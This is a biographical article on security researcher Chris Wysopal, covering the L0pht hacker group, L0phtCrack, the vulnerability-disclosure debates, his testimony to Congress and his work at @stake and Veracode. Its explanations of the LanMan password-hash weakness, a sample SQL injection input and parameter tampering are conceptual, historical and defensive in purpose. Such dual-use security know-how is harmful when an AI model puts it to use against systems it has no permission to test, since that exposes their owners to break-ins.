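# Chris Wysopal: from L0pht hacker "Weld Pond" to co-founder and CTO of Veracode

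## From software engineer to L0pht member, 1987–1998

Chris Wysopal is an American software security specialist. In the 1990s he belonged to the Boston hacker group L0pht (pronounced "loft") under the name Weld Pond, and published flaws that software makers preferred to deny. In 2006 he co-founded Veracode, which sells those makers a service that tests their programs for security flaws, and he was its chief technology officer until 2024.

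Wysopal earned a bachelor's degree in computer and systems engineering from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, in 1987. He had been programming since he was about twelve. He had no computer at home, so he wrote programs on paper and typed them into a machine at the local Radio Shack, as he recalled in The Decibel Podcast's *Chris Wysopal, Founder and CTO of Veracode*. In college he discovered bulletin boards, computers that people dialed into by modem to swap messages and files. Some of the files were about hacking the phone system, and he recalled in MIT Technology Review's *The evolution of cybersecurity* (2019) that he could not get this information anywhere else.

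His first job was at Lotus Development, the spreadsheet company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he stayed seven years. After about a year of consulting, he joined Radnet, a startup that three former Lotus people had founded because they thought Lotus was too slow to bring its Notes software to the internet. Wysopal was the second person they hired. Radnet's users worked through a browser, so anybody on the internet could try to connect, and keeping strangers away from the data was hard. "It was almost like we didn't know how," he told MIT Technology Review. He had been exploring the hacker world in his spare time, and at Radnet he stopped thinking of it as separate from his job.

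### The workshop in the South End

The L0pht began in 1992, when two Boston hackers, Brian Oblivion and Count Zero (John Lester), and their wives rented a loft near their homes in the South End. The men had filled their apartments with computers and radio gear from the flea market at MIT, and the women needed somewhere to make hats. Two friends, Golgo 13 and White Knight, moved their equipment in and helped with the rent. When the hat business closed and freed half the floor, the tenants invited three more people to share the bills: Space Rogue (Cris Thomas), Kingpin (Joe Grand), who was still in high school, and Wysopal. Members told this story in an oral history of the group that Decipher, a security news site, published in 2018. Much of the hardware was free. When a system administrator tipped them off that someone at MIT was throwing away a minicomputer, they would rent a truck and collect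 it.

Wysopal got in through The Works, a bulletin board that local hackers used and anyone could join. It forbade real names, so he chose a handle by pointing at random at a map of the Boston area, according to *LOpht in Transition* (Fitzgerald, 2007). On The Works he met Brian Oblivion, who ran Black Crawling Systems, a more selective board with better technical files. Oblivion insisted on meeting him in person before letting him on. Wysopal had to show that he had skills to contribute and, as he told Decipher, "some hacker cred".

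Exactly when he joined is uncertain. Fisher (2018), in *‘Microsoft Was Freaking Out‘*, the second part of the oral history, quotes him saying he arrived about a year after the space opened, which would mean 1993. Fitzgerald gives late 1992. In *User:Chris Wysopal*, a profile he wrote for the wiki of the software security foundation OWASP, Wysopal dates his research with the group from 1994, and on the podcast he said he got involved "around '94 or '95". Kingpin, who filled the same vacancy, remembers joining in 1992, so the earlier dates seem more likely for when Wysopal started paying rent, and the later ones may mark when he began serious research.

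The order in which he joined is also unclear. Some biographies call him the seventh member, which fits if the four original tenants, Space Rogue and Kingpin all came before him. He remembers four or five people being there when he joined. The podcast Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons calls him one of the original founders, but his own account contradicts this.

For a while the L0pht was mostly a place to go after work. Its members first built a network so that they could play Doom against each other. Wysopal told Bauer, in *Q&A with Chris Wysopal (Weld Pond)*, that he set up the group's first Linux machine in 1994. It was a 486 PC that ran the web server and mail and connected the workshop to the internet through a 28.8-kilobit modem. He also designed and ran the website. Then Mudge (Peiter Zatko) joined and argued that people who liked each other and shared an interest in security should do something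 with it. The group moved to a larger space in Watertown. Count Zero, who had wanted a loose social club, dropped out.

### Tools and advisories

Three terms recur in the group's later work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability. An advisory is a published notice that describes a vulnerability, whom it affects and how to fix it. In the early days, hackers shared exploits among themselves and published little. After the monthly meetings for readers of the hacker magazine *2600*, Boston regulars over 21 went to a bar, where bringing an exploit earned a free round of drinks.

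Wysopal wrote the version of Netcat for Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for business networks, and many administrators still know the tool. *New tool available* (Hobbit, 1995) had announced the original, a small Unix program that reads and writes data across network connections. A tester can use Netcat to connect to a service on another machine, send it any data and see what comes back.

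He published his first advisory in 1996, on parameter tampering in Lotus Domino, according to Black Hat's *Chris Wysopal*, a speaker's biography from the security conference. Domino put Lotus Notes databases on the web. A browser sends such a system values, for instance the number of the document a visitor wants to see; in parameter tampering the visitor edits those values by hand, and a careless server acts on them anyway. This is presumably the flaw he described on The Decibel Podcast, where he said that Lotus thanked him, fixed it right away and invited him and Mudge to explain to its software architects how to prevent the problem. (He put that in 1994. But he also put it a couple of years after he left Lotus, and seven years from his graduation already comes to 1994.)

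Other advisories followed on Windows, Microsoft's web server IIS, and ColdFusion, a system for building websites. In a typical one, Weld Pond (1998) reported in *L0pht Advisory* that Windows NT let any logged-on user take over any port, the numbered channel through which a program receives network traffic. Because this included the ports that NT's own services relied on, an ordinary employee could block a service for everyone else.

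### L0phtCrack

The group's best-known program, a password cracker, grew out of Mudge's job at BBN Technologies, the Cambridge research laboratory that had helped build the early internet. BBN employed several L0pht members at one time or another, including Wysopal. It was bringing in Windows machines, and Mudge had no way to tell whether their passwords were strong. He wrote the cracker in about 24 hours while ill with flu. Wysopal wanted to try writing a Windows interface, and Mudge told him to write one for the cracker.

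Mudge and Weld (1997) released L0phtCrack on 11 April in *L0pht Advisory*. Christien Rioux, then an MIT student known as Dildog and later Wysopal's co-founder at Veracode, told Fisher that Mudge wrote L0phtCrack 1 and Wysopal wrote L0phtCrack 2, which had the graphical interface. His account is slightly simplified, since the first release already included a graphical version, though only the command-line version could try every possible password. Rioux joined the project later, when the group wanted a professional Windows programmer to improve a product that was selling poorly.

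Windows NT did not store passwords as such. It stored hashes, a hash being the output of a calculation that is easy to run forwards and impractical to run backwards. At login the system hashes what the user types and compares. Someone who has obtained the hashes can play the same game, hashing one guess after another until something matches. The guesses may come from a dictionary, or they may run through every combination of characters, which is called brute force. Everything then depends on how many combinations there are, and NT kept, next to a newer hash, an old one inherited from the LAN Manager network software that threw most of them away. Mudge and Weld laid out how the system computed it:

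1. Convert all letters to upper case.
2. Pad or cut the password to exactly fourteen characters.
3. Split it into two halves of seven.
4. Use each half as a key to encrypt the same fixed value, and put the two results side by side.

A US keyboard produces 95 printable characters, or 69 without the 26 lower-case letters. Fourteen characters drawn from those 69 allow 69^14 passwords, about 5.5 × 10^25. But the system hashed each seven-character half separately, so an attacker could search for each half among only 69^7 possibilities, about 7.4 trillion. The system also used no salt, a random value that makes identical passwords hash differently, so a single run through the 7.4 trillion tested both halves of every password in the file. Mudge (1997) wrote in *L0phtcrack 1.5 Lanman / NT password hash cracker*, "You only have to break 7 characters, not 14!" An attacker could also spot passwords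 of seven characters or fewer at a glance, because their second half always hashed to the same constant.

Once L0phtCrack had the password in upper case, it worked out the original capitalization by trying each mixture of upper and lower case against the newer hash, which was case-sensitive. A fourteen-letter password has 2^14, or 16,384, possible mixtures, few enough for a computer to try quickly.

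The group promised that the program would return every password of up to fourteen characters, but its estimates of how long this would take were inconsistent. In April it reported a little over three days for a set of 39 characters (letters, digits and three others) on a 133 MHz Pentium. In July it gave 26 hours for letters alone on a faster machine, and estimated ten and a half days for letters and digits. For the largest set in version 1.5, which had 68 characters, those figures imply roughly five months to two and a half years on one PC, though an attacker with more machines could divide the work. If all fourteen characters had been hashed as a single piece, the search would have taken around three trillion years at the faster of the two rates.

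Microsoft was unimpressed. In *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, 1997), Mike Nash, who ran marketing for Windows NT Server, said that an attacker needed an administrator's password to get the hashes, and that hard-to-guess passwords would defeat a dictionary attack. But brute force can find such passwords given enough time, and version 1.5 largely removed the need for an administrator's password by attacking network logins. When a user logged in over a network, the server sent a random challenge, and the user's machine encrypted it with keys made from the hash. An eavesdropper who recorded the exchange could test guesses against it without an account on the system. NT sent a response based on the old hash along with one based on the new, so the better hash gave no protection. Microsoft issued a fix that turned off the old response, but it shut out Windows 95 machines,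 which Mudge reckoned nearly every office had.

Wysopal and Mudge never quite agreed on the tool's purpose. Wysopal thought administrators could use it to audit their users' passwords, and he believed the first paying customer was the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Mudge saw it as a demonstration that Windows passwords were broken. In iTnews' *Why we need hackers*, he called it a poor way to check for strong passwords, since it usually recovered nearly all of them. The timings partly support Wysopal, because a password with symbols in both halves could take months to crack, so an overnight run did show an administrator which users had chosen weak ones.

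### Internet Explorer 4 and the question of when to publish

Someone who finds a vulnerability has to decide how to disclose it. Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure, which people called "responsible disclosure" in the early 2000s, means telling the vendor first and publishing when a fix is ready.

Rioux firmly believed in full disclosure. His *L0pht Advisory* (DilDog, 1997), dated 1 November 1997, described a buffer overflow in Microsoft's new browser, Internet Explorer 4. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed-size space without checking its length, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where it can run as code. Here, a single click on a link could give a stranger control of a Windows 95 computer. Rioux included a working exploit. There was no fix, so he advised people to stop using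 the browser until Microsoft produced one. The advisory reached Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published security flaws, on 10 November. Three days later, Trott (1997) reported on the same list, in *IE4.0 patch*, that Microsoft had released a patch.

"Microsoft was freaking out about it," Wysopal told Fisher. Eventually the company emailed the group and proposed that the L0pht send it the details of the flaw first, then publish them once Microsoft had released a patch. Wysopal said on The Decibel Podcast that Microsoft argued anyone who really wanted to protect customers would wait. The L0pht had always said it wanted to protect customers, so it agreed.

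Wysopal calls this the first coordinated disclosure. It may have been the first with Microsoft, but his own report to Lotus had gone much the same way, and in April 1997 Mudge told Lange he hoped to give Microsoft a week's notice of the next L0phtCrack. Three months later, Mudge complained that Microsoft had fixed a problem without crediting the people who found it, and said this was why researchers preferred to go public. So the group had been open to coordinated disclosure for some time, but until the email it had lacked a vendor that promised to act. Still, a patch within three days strongly supports Rioux's case for full disclosure, because a researcher who waits has to trust the vendor to act quickly.

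A more basic objection was that the L0pht armed attackers. Marcus Ranum, who built one of the first commercial firewalls, thought the group had used its tools to win attention and had "opened the floodgates" to imitators who treated vulnerabilities almost as a means of blackmail. "They have changed the industry for the worse," he told Fitzgerald. But he considered the members friends and had hired them to review his company's code.

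Wysopal conceded that anyone could use L0phtCrack, but argued in Network Computing's *The Mind of a Hacker* that defenders needed tools "as powerful as the tools people use to break into things". He and Mudge had written in the release notice that people can protect themselves only by fully understanding their vulnerabilities, though they also admitted there that they saw no immediate solution for some of them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier supported them, telling Fitzgerald that vendors used to pretend vulnerabilities were not real and that without tools like L0phtCrack, Microsoft would still be insulting and suing researchers.

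Neither Ranum nor Schneier offered figures, and the answer probably differs from case to case. Other people had posted two NT password tools in the two weeks before L0phtCrack came out, so withholding it would have denied attackers little. The Internet Explorer exploit is harder to defend, because Rioux gave it to everyone when users' only defense was to stop browsing. Wysopal thought the critics should have directed their anger at the companies that sold the faulty software, and he remembers the anger easing only after the group testified before the US Senate in May 1998.

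## Senate testimony, the sale to @stake and rules for reporting flaws, 1998–2005

On 19 May 1998 Wysopal and six other members of the L0pht told a Senate committee how easily someone could break into the country's computers. That morning the committee's chairman, Fred Thompson of Tennessee, also released evidence from the General Accounting Office, which had broken into the State Department's computers at the committee's request, using tools that anyone could download for free. The office had gained enough control to shut the computers down, and the department had largely failed to notice.

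Wysopal told Decipher that how the invitation came about is "still a little bit of a mystery" to him. He had heard that Richard Clarke, a White House security official, suggested the group to the Senate. One of Thompson's aides then visited the workshop in Watertown. Mudge remembers turning down several approaches because the other members were wary of the government, then agreeing once Clarke and his colleagues offered to go through the questions beforehand.

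Mudge also insisted that the seven testify under their hacker names. Thompson attributed this to "the sensitivity of the work done at the L0pht", according to the official transcript, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998). Space Rogue suspects that using the names was partly for show, since he assumes the government had already checked who they were.

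### The thirty minutes

The best-known claim from the hearing, that the seven could take down the internet in under 30 minutes, came from the group's written statement. Thompson asked the panel whether the figure was correct. Mudge said it was, and added that one of them could do it alone "with just a few packets". Wysopal did not speak on the point.

The weakness was in how the internet routes traffic. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces which addresses it can reach to its neighbors, which pass the announcement on. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), the set of rules for these messages, included no way to check whether an announcement was true, so a false one could spread and send traffic the wrong way or nowhere. Mudge said an attacker could cut the big carriers off from one another, so that AT&T could not exchange traffic with MCI, and that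 people would need a few days to work out what was going on.

The group had tried such attacks only in its own labs. Space Rogue also told Decipher that the claim rested on a BGP flaw that Mudge had found and that vendors had patched before the hearing. This weakens the claim considerably, though a patch protects only the operators who install it. Mudge's testimony is also hard to reconcile with Space Rogue's memory. Mudge told Senator Joseph Lieberman that there were dozens of such attacks, and that carriers could block the one he had in mind but would not, because inspecting every packet would slow their networks and give competitors an edge.

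Wysopal thinks the hearing prompted work on a secure version of BGP, but he complained in 2018 that nobody had implemented it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, had published a version called BGPsec in 2017, but operators have hardly used it. They have more widely adopted a simpler safeguard, in which the holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce it. By 2024 these records covered more than half of the internet's routes. The records cannot confirm the rest of a route, so routing in 2026 still depends partly on trust.

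### Who should pay when software fails

Wysopal's own testimony was mostly about the companies that sold faulty software. He introduced himself as a hacker and a programmer with over ten years in the commercial software industry. Security experts, he said, had claimed it would take thousands of years to uncover a Windows NT password, and L0phtCrack did it in days or sometimes hours. (Passwords with symbols could take much longer.)

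He then said that when someone reported a flaw, some manufacturers wrote a fix but didn't publish it until enough people complained. Until then, a customer who called to say that an intruder was using the flaw would get the fix, but the company didn't tell other customers that either the flaw or the fix existed.

Wysopal contrasted this with Kryptonite, a maker of bicycle locks. Its locks cost $30 to $40, and if a thief defeated one, the company paid up to $1,000 for a new bicycle. A software company might persuade a customer to build a whole business on its product, but if the product failed and ruined the business, the company only apologized. Buyers also could not protect themselves by choosing more carefully. Microsoft sold Windows NT as the more secure version of Windows, but Wysopal said no vendor would show a customer how it had designed a product to be secure or checked it for problems.

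In written answers after the hearing, the group said that standard licenses freed software makers from all responsibility. It therefore proposed that customers be able to sue and that vendors have a legal duty to tell customers about vulnerabilities. It also proposed that an independent laboratory with access to the source code test all software meant for public networks, and test it again after every change.

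The bicycle lock is an imperfect comparison. Kryptonite promised a capped sum for one kind of loss, whereas a break-in at an online shop could cost almost anything. The break-in might also be the shop's own fault, since the group conceded in its written statement that customers can configure software in almost endless ways and that a slightly different configuration can open a serious hole. Mudge also pointed out straight away that Kryptonite's locks could be picked. They only had to be hard enough that a novice would move on to the next bike. Still, Wysopal was right about the incentive. A company that loses nothing when its product fails has little reason to delay a release for more testing, and even a capped guarantee would give it one.

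Thompson expected the first big lawsuit to force the issue. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified before the L0pht did, warned against writing standards into law without careful study. Congress did not make software companies liable. The committee held two more hearings that year, one mainly on the Defense Department and one on Social Security and Veterans Affairs, and returned to the subject in 2000. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes government records, judged that many basic questions from 1998 still lacked meaningful answers. It also noted that Congress had held earlier hearings on cybersecurity, though on narrower subjects, contrary to the common belief that this was the first.

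### Joining @stake

Despite the publicity, the members still had day jobs and bought their own equipment. They wanted to do research full time, so they looked for investors and came close to a deal with Cambridge Technology Partners, a consulting firm. To show the firm what it would be buying, Mudge proposed that the group break into its systems, with its permission. Kingpin tried 1234 as the password for the executives' voicemail and heard the vice president who was leading the negotiations. The group now knew the most the firm would pay. The executives realized this within minutes of hearing the results and never spoke to the group again. *'Nothing's Going to Last Forever'* (Fisher, 2018) quotes the lesson Wysopal drew, which was never to let the other side in a negotiation test your network.

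The group joined @stake instead, a security consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Sources date the sale to either 1999 or 2000. The venture capital firm Battery Ventures started @stake in 1999, and the L0pht joined in January 2000, so the earlier date probably refers to the company's founding. Wysopal said he felt easier about joining because people he respected were already there. Another attraction was Dan Geer, a well-known security specialist who was considering becoming its chief technology officer. Through intermediaries, Geer and the L0pht each agreed to join if the other did.

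Wysopal managed @stake's research group, became director of research and development, and was a vice president by 2004. But a new chief executive had fired Space Rogue early on, and Kingpin still regrets that the group did not fight the firing.

Some hackers called the L0pht's members sellouts. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who knew the group, recalled that people mocked hacking as a profession and said she could understand grieving for what the craft had lost. But she thought the change had given many people careers, and she later joined @stake after Wysopal contacted her. Wysopal said the members had wanted to be paid and to carry on exactly as before, but that this may have been "wishful thinking" because hardly anyone paid for research at the time.

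The charge was never very convincing as a complaint about money, since the L0pht had been selling software and consulting for years. It became more convincing once @stake and Microsoft began proposing limits on what researchers should publish.

### A timetable for disclosure

In 1998 the L0pht told the Senate that vendors should get advance notice of a flaw, but that the public should have all the details soon after its discovery. Wysopal's early work at @stake was close to this position. He contributed to RFPolicy, a set of rules by the researcher Rain Forest Puppy, which gave vendors five working days to answer a report before a researcher could publish. In 2001 he founded VulnWatch, a mailing list for announcing vulnerabilities.

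In 2001 two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another), Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's software. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, blamed researchers for publishing what amounted to blueprints for weapons. In November, Microsoft, @stake and four other security companies formed a coalition against full disclosure, Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*. Their first advisory on any flaw would leave out exploit code and any detail that might help an attacker, and they would wait thirty days before publishing more. Poulsen called Wysopal the plan's chief architect.

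Elias Levy, who had moderated the Bugtraq mailing list, said the companies were creating an "information cartel". He had a point, because during the thirty days members could share the details with one another and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement, but not with the public. Marc Maiffret, whose company had found some of the worst holes in Microsoft's web server, predicted that the coalition would brand independent researchers irresponsible and drive some underground. Wysopal answered that he wanted rules "equally stringent" for vendors and researchers.

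In February 2002 Wysopal and Steve Christey submitted a draft to the IETF, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), which critics could hold Wysopal to. Christey worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Their draft divided the work as follows.

| Party | Main duties | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter (whoever tells the vendor) | Check that the flaw is real and new; give the vendor all known details; allow more time if the vendor is acting in good faith | If the vendor asks, hold back details that would help attackers for up to 30 days (the "grace period") |
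| Vendor | Accept reports from anyone, including non-customers; investigate; supply a fix or explain why not; credit reporters who follow the process | Confirm receipt within 7 days; respond clearly within 10; send updates every 7; try to fix the flaw within 30 days of the first report |
| Coordinator (an optional third party) | Settle disputes; help find other affected vendors | Respect the grace period |
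| Customer | Apply the fix without waiting for proof that an attack works; prefer vendors that follow the process | Apply it during the grace period |
| Security community | Track vulnerabilities; agree on terms for describing risk; publicly recognize those who follow the process | None |

If the vendor missed its deadline, the reporter was to work with a coordinator to announce the flaw anyway.

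On paper, the draft was stricter with vendors than with researchers. IETF documents distinguish between what a party MUST do and what it SHOULD do, and nearly every MUST in this draft applied to vendors and none to reporters. But the duty that mattered most to customers, fixing the flaw within thirty days, was only a SHOULD. A vendor that missed that deadline had to give specific reasons, but the draft set no final date for a fix.

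The grace period was also of limited use. The draft warned that attackers could work out a flaw by studying what the patch changed. Gerhard Eschelbeck of the security company Qualys gave Congress figures in 2003 that support the warning. Organizations took about thirty days on average to fix half of their vulnerable machines, and the Blaster worm appeared three weeks after news of the flaw it used. A month's silence would have helped some customers, but many would still have been exposed when it ended, and some attacks would have come before then.

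Wysopal and Christey withdrew the draft, though accounts of Wysopal's career often say that the IETF rejected it. Christey (2002), in *Re*, a message to an IETF mailing list, explained that many people in the organization's security group doubted whether the IETF should set rules for human behavior as well as technical protocols. The two had looked for another organization to take the draft but found no equivalent body that was as open to public comment. People also disagreed about the content, including the thirty days' notice, which some researchers wanted to shorten and some vendors wanted to lengthen.

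### The Organization for Internet Safety

The 2001 coalition meanwhile became the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS), which announced itself in September 2002. Its founders included Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec and @stake, according to Pinsent Masons' *Software security alliance formed*. Christey was not a member, but Wysopal said in *OIS Tackles Vulnerability Reporting* (Fisher, 2003) that the group was starting from something very similar to the IETF draft. OIS published its guidelines in July 2003.

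Researchers attacked the guidelines within days at the Black Hat security conference because they contained no penalty for a vendor that ignored them. OIS members replied that the plan was voluntary and that nobody could police vendors. Thor Larholm of the consultancy PivX Solutions called the guidelines a "political tool" for blaming researchers who refused to follow the vendors' rules. Wysopal conceded part of the criticism, saying, "There's a chance the vendors will not do the right thing" (Fisher, 2003, *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process*). Culp insisted that the guidelines increased the pressure on Microsoft because they gave researchers options if it stalled.

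A year later Dave Aitel, a former @stake consultant who now ran his own security company, accused the OIS of wanting to remove researchers who did not comply and of planning to ask Congress for a law. Wysopal replied in *OIS Fights Internet Danger* (Fisher, 2004) that the document expressly opposed legislation and asked the industry to regulate itself. He added that the group did not know enough to call its process the best.

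Nothing in these reports supports Aitel's charge about a law, but the complaint about penalties was better founded. The only real threat to a slow vendor was publication, and the vendors in the group wanted less of it. Scott Blake, whose company BindView was another founding member, said that the "stick of full disclosure" had worked and that researchers should now ease off. He was in effect admitting that vendors had improved because people published. That did not mean researchers had to keep publishing exploits before a fix existed, and over time most of them came to share Wysopal's view. Wysopal (2021) noted in *2003 Testimony to Congress Proves That We Still Have a Long Way* that researchers and vendors now widely follow this type of process and that it has become an international standard.

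### Before Congress again

On 10 September 2003 Wysopal testified to a House subcommittee, this time in a professional role and under his own name. The Blaster and Sobig outbreaks had happened that summer, and the members wanted to know where software flaws came from and who found them.

He told them that the root cause was faulty software, and that every virus or worm exploited a security flaw in a program's design or implementation. This was true of Blaster, which could spread without any action by the user, but not of every worm. Eschelbeck, on the same panel, pointed out that Sobig relied on people opening an infected attachment.

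Wysopal also defended vulnerability researchers, who in his view were doing the testing that vendors should have done before release. The CERT center, which collects reports of flaws, had tracked 4,200 vulnerabilities the year before. He said almost all of them had patches by the time they became public, because researchers had told the vendors first. This is good evidence that coordinated disclosure had become normal among people who disclosed at all, but it doesn't cover the flaws that attackers kept to themselves. Wysopal called those a very serious problem and said the only answer was to design software without such flaws.

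Wysopal admitted that no program could be completely secure. But he said, without giving figures, that @stake had tested software for many vendors and saw a "vast difference" in the number of flaws depending on whether the developers had thought about security from the start.

So he asked for an "electrical code" for building software, and a way to make sure companies followed it. The government could begin by testing the security of what it bought. If it publicly rejected a product, other buyers would hesitate to buy it. He also supported some limited regulation where lives were at risk, such as in power grids connected to the internet, though he accepted that it would slow innovation. This does not really conflict with his insistence that the OIS wanted no legislation, because he wanted to keep the law out of how researchers reported flaws but thought it might have a place in how companies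 built software. Liability, the L0pht's main demand in 1998, did not come up in his spoken testimony.

### Geer's dismissal and the sale to Symantec

Two weeks after the House hearing, @stake lost Geer, whose arrival had helped persuade the L0pht to join. He and six other specialists had published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger because a single flaw could affect nearly every computer at once. @stake, which had Microsoft as a client, announced that Geer no longer worked there. It said that it had not approved the report and did not share its opinions.

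The L0pht had made much the same argument to the Senate in 1998. In written answers, the group named the lack of diversity in operating systems as a problem and warned that an enemy could use one defect to disrupt most American businesses and government computers. Wysopal's hacker name is among the signatures. Geer's dismissal was the best evidence for the old charge of selling out, at least against the company, because its chief technology officer could no longer say in public what its researchers had told Congress before they joined. Wysopal stayed at @stake, and he and Geer later wrote an essay together.

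Symantec, the maker of Norton AntiVirus and a fellow founder of the OIS, bought @stake in the autumn of 2004, and Wysopal became a director of development there. Symantec also acquired L0phtCrack and a prototype that @stake had built to search compiled programs for flaws.

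## Veracode and the book on security testing, 2006–2024

In 2006 Wysopal and Rioux founded Veracode in Burlington, Massachusetts, and the company bought that prototype from Symantec. In a mailing-list thread titled *Dr. Dobb's*, the moderator mistook Veracode for a Symantec service. Wysopal (2007) replied that Veracode was a separate company and that @stake had developed the technology. Five hours later Mudge (2007) corrected him, writing that the L0pht had started the code and then sold it to @stake.

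Rioux wrote much of the software and is the company's main patent holder. He had worked out the core method well before Veracode existed. The US patent office published his application, *Software analysis framework* (Rioux, 2004), while he was still at @stake. Wysopal had managed the software's development more than he had written the code. According to O'Reilly's biography of him, he was responsible at Symantec for the engineers who built the analysis technology. At Veracode he became chief technology officer.

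Dark Reading's *Startup Veracode Launches* reprinted the company's announcement, which listed a third founder, Mike Pittenger, also from @stake. Later accounts usually leave him out. The chief executive, Matthew Moynahan, came from Symantec, which was among the investors who put in $19.5 million.

### How binary static analysis works

Veracode's business was application security, the work of finding, fixing and preventing vulnerabilities in software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the instructions that the computer runs. Static analysis examines a program for flaws without running it. Binary static analysis does this to the compiled program, so it needs no source code. Veracode's first customers uploaded a binary and got a report within 72 hours.

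Take an online shop with a box where customers type an order number to check on a delivery. The program pastes whatever they type between the quotation marks of a database command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '...'`

A customer who types 1042 sees order 1042. But someone who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every order in the shop. This is SQL injection, after SQL, the language of the command. A binary analyzer would find it roughly as follows:

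1. Translate the binary into an intermediate representation, a uniform description of the program that other tools can search.
2. Rebuild the control flow, meaning which instructions can run after which. In the shop's program, the database call can follow the reading of the box with no check in between.
3. Rebuild the data flow, meaning where each value comes from and where it goes. The typed text goes into a variable, then into the command, then to the database.
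4. Search for any path that takes untrusted input to a dangerous operation without making it safe.
5. Report the path, so that a programmer can see where to break it.

Rioux's method refines the models of control flow and data flow repeatedly, because each can reveal something about the other. For instance, if a program calculates which instruction to run next, the analyzer can follow that jump only once it knows the possible values. The search for flaws is a separate stage. In his 2012 talk *Lessons Of Binary Analysis*, Rioux listed it as its own component alongside the modeler and the intermediate representation.

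To repair the shop's program, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?`, and passes the typed text to the database separately. The database then treats all of the text, including any quotation marks, as an order number. Because the typed text no longer enters the command, the warning disappears at the next scan.

The main advantage of scanning binaries was commercial. "Any company is scared to death of their source code getting pirated," Moynahan said in Xconomy's *Closing the Back Door*, and vendors could submit a binary without handing over the source. A large buyer such as Boeing or Barclays could ask a vendor to have its product scanned before the sale. Veracode was a private version of the independent testing laboratory that the L0pht had proposed to the Senate, but it could not make anyone submit a program, so it depended on buyers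 big enough to insist.

Moynahan also said that the service followed all possible paths "almost infinitely". No tool can do this, because a single loop can produce more paths than a computer could ever check. An analyzer has to approximate, so it sometimes raises a false alarm about a path the program would never take and sometimes misses a real path. In Veracode's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011), Wysopal conceded both kinds of error without saying how common they were. He also wrote that only "expensive humans" could find flaws in a program's design.

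In the shop example, anyone who types 1042 still sees order 1042 after the repair, whoever placed it. This is an authorization error, and no dangerous path reveals it, because every instruction does what the programmer wrote. The program lacks a rule for who may see which order, and an analyzer cannot infer from the binary what rule the shop wanted.

### The Art of Software Security Testing

Wysopal's book *The Art of Software Security Testing*, published by Addison-Wesley in November 2006, was for people who look for such mistakes by hand. He wrote it with Lucas Nelson, Dino Dai Zovi and Elfriede Dustin, a well-known author on ordinary software testing. The main audience was testers, whose job was to confirm that a program worked and who had usually left security to specialists.

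Geer, who had lost his job at @stake three years earlier, wrote the foreword, which the bookseller Powell's has put online with the preface. He wrote that while ordinary testers check whether a product does what it should, security testers have to check whether it does anything it shouldn't, a question with no natural end. He thought every successful product would face such tests anyway, so a company could decide only who would run them first.

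In the preface, Wysopal and his co-authors complained that vendors waited for outsiders to report flaws and then issued patches. They gave the example of a flaw in how Windows software handled WMF image files, which criminals in Russia were using in December 2005 to take over the computers of people browsing the web before Microsoft had a fix. Coordinated disclosure could not have helped, because the people who found the flaw did not intend to tell Microsoft. The book therefore urged vendors to test throughout development and customers to demand proof of that testing, preferably from a trusted third party. This advice follows from the argument, but Wysopal had just co-founded Veracode, which sold that kind of third-party testing.

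The first of the book's three parts covers how vulnerabilities get into programs and how to decide what to test first. The second and longest teaches how to attack networks, websites, and programs running on the tester's own machine. The third is a single chapter on how to determine whether an attacker could use a crash to take control of the computer.

Most of the attacks are forms of fault injection, which means giving a program input that its developers did not expect and watching what it does. The tester first lists everything the program accepts, such as form fields, files and typed commands, and can ask the developers for details that an outsider would have to guess. The tester then sends the program bad inputs, which a fuzzer can generate at random. To choose the inputs, the tester can use a proxy, which intercepts each message between the browser and the server and holds it until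 the tester has read and changed it.

Suppose the online shop tries to fix its authorization error by removing the box and showing each customer a list of their own orders after login. The browser still sends an order number with each click. A tester using WebScarab, a free proxy that has its own chapter in the book, clicks on order 1042, intercepts the request and changes the number to 1043 before sending it on. If another customer's order comes back, the error is still there. This technique, parameter tampering, was the subject of Wysopal's first advisory. A tester who knows whose order 1043 is can use it to catch an error that Veracode's scanner would probably miss.

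Reviewers disagreed about how much a tester could learn from 250 pages. The reviewer for Dr. Dobb's' *The Art of Software Security Testing*, a tester, liked the free tools and the way the authors combined the attacker's view from outside with the developer's from inside. Elizabeth Zwicky, in *book reviews* (Zwicky, Chow and Farrow, 2007), called it sane and sober but "unsatisfying". She was not sure whom it was for, and thought testers new to security would not learn enough from it to tell an important vulnerability from a minor one. She also objected to what she called a gratuitous advertisement for a Symantec product. (The book appeared under the Symantec Press name.)

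Carnal0wnage's *The Art of Software Security Testing Book Review* (2008) gave the book four stars but said it was not the "one-stop shop" promised in the preface, describing it as a mile wide and an inch deep. The reviewer was most critical of the chapter on crashes, because it squeezed exploit writing into 25 pages. This supports Zwicky's doubt, since that chapter was meant to teach testers to judge how serious a flaw was. The authors had invited the question about readers by listing ten kinds in the preface, from security engineers to classroom instructors.

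### Looking for backdoors

A scanner built to find mistakes might also find backdoors, which are ways around a program's login or other security controls, often put there deliberately. Wysopal and his colleague Chris Eng, who ran security services at Veracode, proposed searching for them with static analysis in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2007. In 2010 they published an updated version with their colleague Tyler Shields in a German data protection journal.

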